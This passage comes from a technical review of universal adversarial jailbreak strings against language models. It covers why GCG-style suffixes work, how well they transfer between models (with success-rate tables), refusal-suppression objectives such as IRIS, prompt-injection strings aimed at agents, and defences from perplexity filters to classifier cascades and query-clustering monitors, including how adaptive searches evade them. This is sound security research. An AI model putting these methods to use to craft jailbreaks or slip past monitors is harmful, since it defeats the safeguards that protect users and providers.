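where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no strings in common. The inequality is correct but doesn't help here. A generator that mostly writes new strings shares almost nothing with a list of 1,686 old ones, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any difference in success. Only experiments can show that the new strings are as good as the old.

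The distribution view also does not explain why the strings work. It implies that they share statistical features, but does not identify which features matter or what they do inside the model. Measuring the dominance scores of generated strings would help show whether the generator has learned to produce strings that hijack the template tokens, or whether some strings succeed without hijacking and so are universal for another reason.

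### Rivals or levels of one process

Most of these accounts are complementary. Shallow training explains why a single decision at the start of the answer matters so much, hijacking explains how a string influences that decision, and the refusal direction explains what changes when it does. *SALSA* describes the population of strings that can have this effect.

Other findings support the connection. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of harm is much easier to read from the template tokens that introduce its turn, which GCG suffixes hijack, than from the tokens of its answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the string's contribution along a direction that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones also correlated with universality.

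Researchers disagree over whether a string removes the model's internal signal of harm or only stops that signal from causing a refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the signal survives. On Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, they found about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, that stopped supporting refusal during successful attacks, while a similar number, mostly in middle layers, supported it more strongly. Weakening eight of the heads that had stopped supporting refusal, with no jailbreak in the prompt, raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95% on Llama-3 and 82% on Llama-2. Weakening about 20 random heads raised it to 4% and 10%.

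The evidence for a surviving signal is less clear. Yin and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the middle-layer activations, so a strong push against refusal counts the same as a strong push towards it. Even so, the average was 28% lower during attacks than on ordinary harmful requests for Llama-3, and 44% lower for Llama-2. Their detector, which reads a broader set of activations, provides better evidence because it could often identify harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. Most likely, information about harm remains in the model while the signal that triggers refusal weakens. This is compatible with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who measured the refusal direction only at the last template token.

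The studies also disagree about where in the model the important change occurs. Yin and colleagues found most of the vulnerable heads in the first few layers, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues found a link between universality and hijacking only in later layers. The disagreement may arise because the studies used different models and attacks; Yin and colleagues combined GCG with several kinds of readable jailbreak. It is also possible that early layers determine whether an attack works at all and later layers determine how widely it works.

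Most of the detailed evidence comes from GCG strings and from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Researchers have confirmed the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the hijacking experiments went only up to 8 billion. Hijacking also can't be the only way past a refusal, because handwritten jailbreaks can work too, and the one tested had much lower dominance than the GCG suffixes.

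Strings that defeat classifiers are even harder to explain. Hayase and colleagues found a suffix that worked on almost every text against OpenAI's moderation classifier. That classifier doesn't write an answer, so the suffix can't work by weakening a refusal or changing how an answer begins. Hijacking could still apply if a classifier combines its whole input at one position before deciding, but Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only chat models.

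## Whether strings transfer to other models

A string that works on many prompts may not work on many models. Let $U_M(s)$ be the universality of string $s$ on model $M$. A search on model A lowers the loss on A, and a test on held-out prompts can show that $U_A(s)$ is high. Neither step involves model B, so $U_B(s)$ could be high or low. For example, even if "blick dorp wug" gets the cooking assistant to give nine of ten dessert recipes, another company's assistant may still refuse all ten.

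Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, provide a clear case. They used GCG and three of its variants to find universal strings on Vicuna-7B, then tried the strings on the same 388 requests with several models:

| Search method | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AttnGCG | 64.4% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| I-GCG | 81.2% | 12.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
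| GCG-Hij | 63.7% | 37.9% | 0% | 1.6% |

The GCG string worked on most requests to Vicuna and almost none to the other three models. Universality on Vicuna didn't predict the ranking on GPT-3.5, where the least universal string transferred best and the most universal one came third. When Jeong and colleagues spread GCG's tokens through the request instead of appending them all, success fell to 63.4% on Vicuna but rose to 50.8% on GPT-3.5. Each method seems to have supplied only one string, so another run could change the ranking, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Vicuna and GPT-4o.

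Meade and colleagues also found that strings worked on new requests but often failed on other models. On four models with light safety training, their strings worked even better on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search, and they also worked on requests from quite different domains. The paper's title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, refers to the failures on other models.

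### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tried to make their strings transfer by adding up the loss over several models as well as several requests:

$$\hat{L}(s) = \sum_{M}\sum_{i=1}^{25} L_M(x_i, s)$$

They ran this search twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, with different random seeds. A third run added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, two other open models of the time. They then tested the three strings on 388 new requests to commercial models:

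| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| At least one of four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

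The fourth string in the last row is the other three joined together. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues report 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and they don't explain the difference. They also scored PaLM-2 more leniently than the other models. They sampled eight answers for each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so with four strings the 66.0% allows up to 32 tries per request.

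Even with these qualifications, single strings clearly transferred to several commercial models whose weights the researchers had not seen. The exception was Claude 2, where trying all four strings succeeded on only 8 of the 388 requests. Adding the Guanaco models to the search seemed to help a great deal on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4, though with so few strings, luck could account for some of that.

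Zou and colleagues report success rates near 100% on several open models. On one of these, Pythia-12B, asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked as well, so the high rate there is not evidence that the string did more than that request.

Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, success on the commercial models rose for the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The search seems to have overfit to the source models rather than the prompts. The researchers kept the string with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so an earlier string from the same run might have transferred better.

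### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with three sets of source models from the 2023 study: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They made three strings for each set and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard to judge the responses and measured how much the strings raised the success rate compared with using no string.

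Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama-2 chat, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The other seven had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example answers. Strings transferred to some of these seven, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to OpenChat-3.5. They had almost no effect on the preference-optimised models, and the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Three strings and 25 requests give only 75 tests for each set of source models, so a true success rate of a few per cent could still produce no successes.

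The test requests were the same 25 that the search had used. Failure to generalise to new prompts therefore can't explain the result.

Using preference-optimised models as the source didn't improve transfer. Strings from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. These failures are weak evidence about whether working strings transfer, because many of these strings hardly worked on the model they were optimised on. Those optimised on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of the three strings optimised on both Llama-2 models together got no harmful answers from either.

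Another experiment gives better evidence that the kind of training matters. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an adversarial string, the copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, averaged over five test sets, so it had learned to refuse almost as well as the original. But GCG found working strings for the copy within a few steps, whereas the original was slow and difficult to attack.

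### How far the two studies conflict

Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the 2023 results. When they used the original phrase-matching judge and the original kind of test requests, their success rates on four open models were close to or above the earlier ones. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The judge and the way of counting account for part of the apparent disagreement. Phrase matching is the looser of the two judges. The earlier study's headline rates also count a request as a success if any of several strings works, while Meade and colleagues averaged over strings. Suppose three strings get another cooking assistant to answer 60%, 6% and 0% of dessert requests. The same experiment could then give a success rate of 60% for the best string, 22% on average, or between 60% and 66% if a request counts when at least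 one string works.

Transfer also depends on the target model. The clearest failures in 2024 were on Llama-2, Gemma and Starling, and the clearest successes in 2023 were on GPT-3.5. Preference optimisation alone can't explain the difference, because OpenAI had used it on GPT-3.5 too. Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

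The remaining disagreement is about reliability. The 2023 results prove that some strings transfer to some models. Meade and colleagues show that an ordinary GCG run usually doesn't produce a string that transfers to most models, though they say explicitly that such strings may exist. This seems to be the right reading of both papers, and it means that the number of strings a researcher tries matters a lot.

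### Adding refusal suppression

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) made 50 strings, each optimised on one request and one model, and found that fewer than 10% of such strings were strongly universal and transferable. If one string in ten transfers well, the chance that a set contains at least one such string is 27% for a set of three and more than 99% for a set of 50. A study that averages three strings and a study that picks the best of 50 could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

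When each ordinary GCG string was used only on its own request, the highest transfer rate was 22% on one version of Mistral-7B and 50% on Vicuna-7B. Choosing the best of 50 strings raised these rates to 82% and 94%. The rate stayed low on Llama-2 and Llama-3, which fits the results of Meade and colleagues.

Their own method, IRIS, adds the refusal direction to the search objective:

$$L(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(t \mid x+s) + \beta\sum_{h}(\hat{r}\cdot h)^2$$

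Here $t$ is the target text, $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, and the sum covers the model's activations $h$ at the last input token in every layer. The second term shrinks the refusal signal towards zero. IRIS uses $\beta = 0.75$, and its target is the model's own answer after the refusal direction has been removed from its activations. With a separate search for each request on Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 2% of the time and IRIS 58%. Most of that gain came from the refusal term, since IRIS still reached about 50% with a stock opening as the target.

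The next table shows how often one string found on Llama-3 worked on 50 new requests to OpenAI's models. AutoDAN is a genetic search that starts from a jailbreak written by a person.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

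On GPT-4o, refusal suppression added 20 points to both methods, raising AutoDAN from 56% to 76%. The 56% is probably due largely to AutoDAN's handwritten starting text. For strings that a program finds from scratch, the relevant figure is 22% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 35%).

The version with the handwritten start also worked on early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One string succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. On a separate set of 200 requests, scored by a different judge, the rate for GPT-4o was 56%. OpenAI's interface for o1 blocked some prompts before they reached the model, so a rate measured there applies to the whole service.

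The paper is unclear about whether the researchers used the target model's answers to choose the best string. It first defines the best string separately for each pair of source and target models, and choosing it that way would take 2,500 answers from the target (50 strings on 50 requests). It later says that the single-string test needs only 50 answers, which implies that the researchers chose the string using Llama-3. If they did use the target's answers, the results would partly reflect a small search on the target rather than pure transfer.

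### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues found that the best overall predictor of a string's success on a new request was how far it pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. They also tested transfer between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The same pattern held from Llama to Qwen. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 3.8 times as high, and requests with a stronger refusal signal were harder to jailbreak. The measured features together explained about 35% of the variation.

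In the other direction, strings from Qwen worked so rarely on Llama that no predictor was statistically significant. Transfer is therefore not symmetrical, and strings may transfer better from a model that is hard to jailbreak to an easier one than the other way round. IRIS strings show a similar pattern. Those optimised on Llama-3 worked 82–90% of the time on Vicuna and Mistral but only 8% of the time on Llama-2. Two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and only a closed model's developer can measure its refusal direction.

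Ball and colleagues also rewarded this push during a GCG search on Llama-3.2-1B. The success rate on other requests to the same model rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, measured across 40,000 combinations of string and request. This supports the claim that the push matters, though a property that predicts transfer is not necessarily a good search objective. The improvement was much smaller than the one reported for IRIS, which also used a better target text and a different model.

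Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, report that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is on its source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They made source models more like a target by training them on the target's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks then transferred better. This training included none of the target's refusals, so the shared weakness probably doesn't come from safety training alone.

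This supports the idea that training on ChatGPT's outputs made Vicuna a good source for attacks on GPT-3.5. However, Sitawarin and colleagues found that fine-tuning their surrogate model to imitate Llama-2 did not help them attack it, although their attack also queried Llama-2 during the search.

An attacker can also use several different source models, so that a string doesn't depend on the quirks of one. GCG can add gradients directly only when the models share a vocabulary, but a search without gradients can combine models with different vocabularies. Nurlanov and colleagues used such a search to add Llama-3 to a group of older models, and the success rate on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%. Those percentages match 5 and 9 successes out of 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their method can also try many strings per request, so neither figure is the transfer rate of one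 fixed string.

### Newer models

Transfer to GPT-3.5 is a poor predictor of transfer to newer models, although papers still test on it. *TAO-Attack* found a string on Vicuna that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The generator in *SALSA* reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though with 100 strings per request.

The most careful recent test concerns prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) placed adversarial strings around an instruction hidden in data that an AI agent would read, such as an email. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, and a program checked this by inspecting the result. They found the strings on Qwen3-4B and chose 20 combinations of user task and hidden instruction on which the strings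 had worked at least some of the time, so that a failed search would not be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

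Strings optimised over many tasks kept about three quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, compared with two fifths for strings optimised on one task. Optimising over many tasks therefore seems to help strings transfer to related models, but doesn't guarantee it. Almost nothing transferred outside the Qwen family. The result may not apply directly to jailbreaks, because the hidden instruction asks for an action that the agent might well perform if its own user requested it.

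Despite GPT-5's low transfer rate, a text-only search run directly against it succeeded in 4.7% of trials and worked at least once on 30% of the combinations tested. Most of those attacks were readable text, and unlike a string transferred from Qwen, the search could adapt to GPT-5's answers.

*JailBound* (2026) reports much higher transfer for prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B: 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These are averages over a collection of optimised prompts, so they don't show how well a single fixed string would transfer. The most aggressively optimised prompts transferred less well than a group the search had selected for sensitivity to safety (38.2% against 56.8% on Gemini 3 Pro). The paper suggests that they overfit to the source model, which is also how Zou and colleagues explained the decline in transfer late in their search.

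Very little has been published about whether a single fixed string transfers to models released in 2026. The newest commercial targets in these studies date from late 2025, and the tests on them used either prompt injection or collections of prompts. *JailBound* found that Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from early 2026, was among the most susceptible models it tested, but it also used a collection of prompts. The closest evidence for fixed jailbreak strings comes from Jeong and colleagues. Their best string from Vicuna worked on 6.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their best result on GPT-4o was 1.8%. Vicuna is a 2023 model and quite unlike either target, so a string from a more recent open model might do better.

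## Defences and how to test them

Developers can defend against adversarial strings at several points. They can filter or rewrite a string before the model reads it, or train the model further so that the string loses its effect. They can also use safeguard classifiers to check the exchange between the user and the model. To disrupt the search that produces these strings, they can withhold feedback, limit queries and monitor traffic.

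### Filtering and rewriting the string

GCG's strings look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject text that nobody would plausibly write. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives each of the six tokens in "How do I make custard?" a probability of 0.1, and each of the three in "blick dorp wug" a probability of 0.0001. The request alone has a perplexity of 10, and appending the string raises it to 100. Appending the same string to a 60-token request would raise it only to about 14. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by measuring the perplexity of short stretches of the prompt separately.

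*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter soon after GCG appeared. The filters caught nearly every GCG string on five open models, but the basic filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%.

Error rates like these are a serious problem because most traffic is harmless. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 10,000 of every million harmless requests. If the same traffic contains 100 attacks and the filter catches them all, only about one in 100 flagged requests is an attack. At 9%, the filter would flag 90,000 harmless requests. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one request in ten, and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

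An attacker can respond by searching for strings that jailbreak the model and are also probable text. In 2023, GCG had difficulty finding such strings. At a setting where nearly all its strings passed the basic filter, only about 20% passed the windowed one. But later methods such as GASP and AutoDAN produce readable text, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject.

Another option is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, since a gibberish string rarely survives rewriting. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this:

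| Model | Success with GCG string | After paraphrasing | With no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request anyway. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10–15%. The paraphraser is itself a language model, so an attacker can target it. Researchers with white-box access to a paraphraser found an input that made it reproduce a 10-token adversarial string exactly, though this would be harder if the paraphraser's weights were secret.

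Another defence splits tokens at random, for example "custard" into "cust" and "ard", to break up the combinations that an adversarial string depends on. This lowered GCG's success on Vicuna only from 79% to 52%, and it raised the success of harmful requests without an adversarial string from 6% to 11%. The increase suggests that trained refusal depends partly on text being split in the usual way.

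### Changing the model

Adversarial training generates attacks while the model is learning and teaches it to resist them. It is the standard defence for image classifiers, where a single gradient step can produce an attack. A GCG string can take hours to find, so Jain and colleagues trained on jailbreaks written by people. GCG's success rate stayed at 95–96%. Qi and colleagues used deeper safety training, which taught a model to recover from harmful openings. This did better, but on one of their test sets it only halved GCG's success rate.

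More recent methods change how the model represents requests internally and need no adversarial strings for training. One of the best known, circuit breakers (2024), trains the model so that its activations on harmful requests point away from their original direction.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, argue that ordinary safety training changes what a model does with a harmful request but barely changes how the model represents it. Their method, LIRA, trains on pairs of instructions. For the cooking assistant, a pair might be a custard request that it refuses and the same request with a bypass that the developers installed themselves. Training makes the assistant respond to the bypassed request as it originally responded to the plain one. The weight updates come only from the positions of the instruction's tokens, so the model has to represent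 the instruction differently and can't just learn new opening words for its response.

An extended version, AdLIRA, trains two parts of the model against each other. After LIRA has trained the middle third of the layers, AdLIRA trains the first third to produce new internal representations that bring the harmful behaviour back. The next round of LIRA removes those representations, and the cycle repeats.

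Easley and Farquhar attacked each version of Gemma 2 9B with PEZ, the search by Wen and colleagues that rounds vectors to real tokens. They also let an attacker adjust the embeddings freely, which gives a rough upper limit on what a search over real tokens could achieve.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Success of PEZ strings | Success of embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 57.1% | 95.3% |
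| With circuit breakers | 22.2% | 93.7% |
| With LIRA | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| With AdLIRA | 1.5% | 49.2% |

With AdLIRA, this model refused none of the harmless test requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.2 points. The smaller Gemma 2 2B's score fell by 5.9 points.

The 1.5% is limited evidence of robustness, because PEZ came near the bottom in both equal-compute comparisons of optimisers. Easley and Farquhar chose PEZ because they could tune it to succeed on Gemma far more often than GCG, but a stronger search might still get through LIRA. The embedding attack's 49% suggests that successful attacks remain to be found. Easley and Farquhar excluded attacks that reword the request, and they note that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

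AnchorRep, by Wertheizer and colleagues, aims to block strings that an attacker has found on another model. Training runs the same 30 harmful requests through the defended model and an "anchor", a different model whose weights stay fixed, and pushes the defended model's representations of them away from the anchor's. Other terms in the loss train the defended model to refuse harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original. Training takes 15–30 minutes on one GPU and adds no computational overhead when the model is run.

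The team tested five defended models with 2,000 GCG prompts, 100 from each of 20 source models. Strings from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, compared with 36% on Mistral-7B without the defence. The defence also cut the success rate of strings reused on unrelated requests to Mistral from 51% to 1.8%. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound risky changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Circuit breakers also blocked transferred strings on Llama-3-8B, but they turned 77% of the model's harmless answers into garble.

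AnchorRep's results are better supported than the explanation for them. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that strings transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways. Similarity predicted transfer within families of related models (rank correlation 0.91) but not between families (−0.34), and transfer between unrelated models is a central part of the problem that the defence addresses. On Mistral, removing the repulsion term from the loss left the attack success rate at zero but raised refusals of harmless requests by 32 points. Repulsion alone stopped nearly all attacks but garbled answers to harmless requests. Either part of the loss can apparently block the strings, and combining them keeps the model usable.

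Attacks that searched directly against the defended models were more successful. Across five attacks and five models, AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 cases and raised it in none. But embedding attacks still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which rewrites the request in readable language, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3, down from 50% without AnchorRep.

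Another possible defence is to weaken the attention links that strings exploit, as in the hijacking suppression test, which needs no retraining. None of these methods protects a model once an attacker has its weights and can fine-tune it. Jain and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker can remove the trained refusal and doesn't need an adversarial string.

### Classifiers around the exchange

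A safeguard classifier can catch a harmful answer even when the string has overcome the model's refusal. Sharma and colleagues train Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and software varies them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, developers edit the list and generate new data.

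In automated tests, a model guarded by these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Those figures come from an improved version of the prototype that people in Anthropic's reward programme had tested. They found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the improved version. The human test therefore shows what a strict classifier can withstand, and is weaker evidence about the version that was practical enough to deploy.

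Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack the version of the system that Anthropic would deploy. The disguised requests and answers that had got past the older classifiers also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one such attack and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that reduced the model's performance less.

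Their final system works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations, scores the exchange as the model writes. This takes almost no extra computation.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer together, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to refuse.

A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so the system can tolerate many of them. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful.

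The next table compares this system with three earlier ones. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
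| Single classifier reading the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The newer design clearly uses much less computation. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design as rebuilt for this comparison, so the improvement is smaller than the older design's other figure of 0.38% suggests.

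The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, the last would still have done at least this well about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. A gap that large in favour of the newer systems would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, though the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

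No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme found some universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. Constitutional Classifiers were also one of the two systems that UK AISI's search defeated using only feedback on whether each attempt was flagged.

### Making the search harder

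A provider can make each query reveal less by withholding probabilities, which prevents the attacker from calculating the exact loss. Refusals can also reveal information. If the cooking assistant and its classifier refuse in different words, an attacker can tell which of them a string has already overcome. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore recommends giving every kind of refusal the same format and response time. It also advises against using publicly available models as filters, presumably because they would make ideal surrogates. However, uniform refusals tell people with harmless requests less about why the service refused them.

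Limits on the number of queries only slow a search. With a limit of 1,000 a day per account, the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers would take one account almost two years, but 100 accounts less than a week. To prevent this, the provider has to recognise that the accounts are working together.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that groups similar queries from all users. The monitor, based on the one by Brown and colleagues, uses an embedding model to add each query to the group closest to it in meaning, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Once a group has five members, a language model reads a sample and decides whether the sampled queries together look like an attack. If they do, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group.

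The researchers ran two automated searches on 35 harmful requests, with only blocked-or-not feedback:

| Search | Success against a classifier alone | With monitoring added |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's method | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt | 80% | 9% |

Monitoring worked because an ordinary search sends many similar queries. Once the monitor blocked that group of queries, every answer was the same and the search got no useful feedback. But harmless users also send similar queries, and a blocked group stays blocked for everyone, so the share of harmless requests refused rose from 0.35% to 3.5%.

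The monitor also failed against searches that the researchers adapted to it, which succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers tested their own versions of the defence, using general-purpose models as classifiers, so a provider's specially trained system might do better. They still consider monitoring promising, and systems that link queries in other ways may not have these weaknesses.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

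Without the adapted searches, the monitor would have looked close to a solution. Many published defences have been tested only in this easier way. If the developer of the cooking assistant collects 500 known strings, including "blick dorp wug", and blocks them all, a test on those strings will show an attack success rate of 0%. But an attacker who searches against the new version may find a new string, such as "tarn olu fip", as quickly as before.

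Let $U_d(s)$ be the universality of string $s$ on a system with defence $d$. A static test uses an old collection of strings, $S_{\text{old}}$. An adaptive test uses $S_B(d)$, the strings that an attacker can find by searching against the defended system with budget $B$. If the attacker can also try the old strings, then

$$\max_{s \in S_{\text{old}}} U_d(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S_B(d)} U_d(s)$$

A static test therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, and the true figure may be far higher.

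Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special instructions, further training, filters and hidden checks on the model's behaviour. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computation. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

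Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. Circuit breakers failed in every case. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, which *Claudini*'s attacks also defeated, rose from 2% with a standard set of old attacks to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together solved every task.

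These results provide little evidence about universal strings in particular. Many of the successful attacks were readable text written for one task, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based token searches still too unreliable to recommend. The tests also did not include Constitutional Classifiers. The results do show that a defence's success against old attacks is poor evidence of its robustness to new ones, whatever their type.

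Running GCG unchanged on a defended model is a better test than replaying old strings, but it is not fully adaptive. GCG minimises the token-forcing loss, and a defence may work by making a low loss a less reliable sign of a successful jailbreak. An adaptive attacker would notice this and change the objective. The direct tests of LIRA and AnchorRep mostly used general-purpose attacks, so their results are best read as provisional.

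No test can prove that a defence is secure. Even with a fixed attack, zero successes in 50 independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. A good evaluation can report only that capable people tried hard to break the defence, what access and budget they had, and how far they got.

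### Whether a higher cost is enough

A defence may be useful even if an attacker can eventually break it. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that searches over text already take 100,000 to a million times more computation than attacks on images, so a defence that required much more still would have practical value. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US advocacy group ARI, compares AI security to preventing fraud and burglary. Burglars can break a window, but alarms, cameras and the risk of prison deter most of them, and good defenders learn from each break-in.

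Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call filters a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. But they object to treating a modest cost as real security. If an attacker can break a defence with a day on a cluster of rented processors, the defence's security doesn't rest on computational difficulty as encryption's does.

Universal strings weaken the argument from cost, because one attacker pays for the search and everyone else can copy the result. A \$10,000 search costs \$10 per person if 1,000 people use the string, but \$1,000 per person if the provider blocks it after ten people have used it. The speed of the response can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the search. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed working on fast responses instead of perfect robustness, and tried to block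 whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. Blocking only the original string would not be enough, since an attacker could make small changes to it.

Defences that make a successful attack take more effort work best for a hosted service that can monitor its traffic and ban accounts. They don't help when the attacker needs to succeed only once or can search unnoticed on an open model.

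### How well deployed safeguards hold up

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, in the looser sense of a general technique. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. The newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found that protection varied hugely between providers, between types of harmful request, and between open and closed models.

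Xander Davies, whose team at the institute does this testing, gives approximate times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
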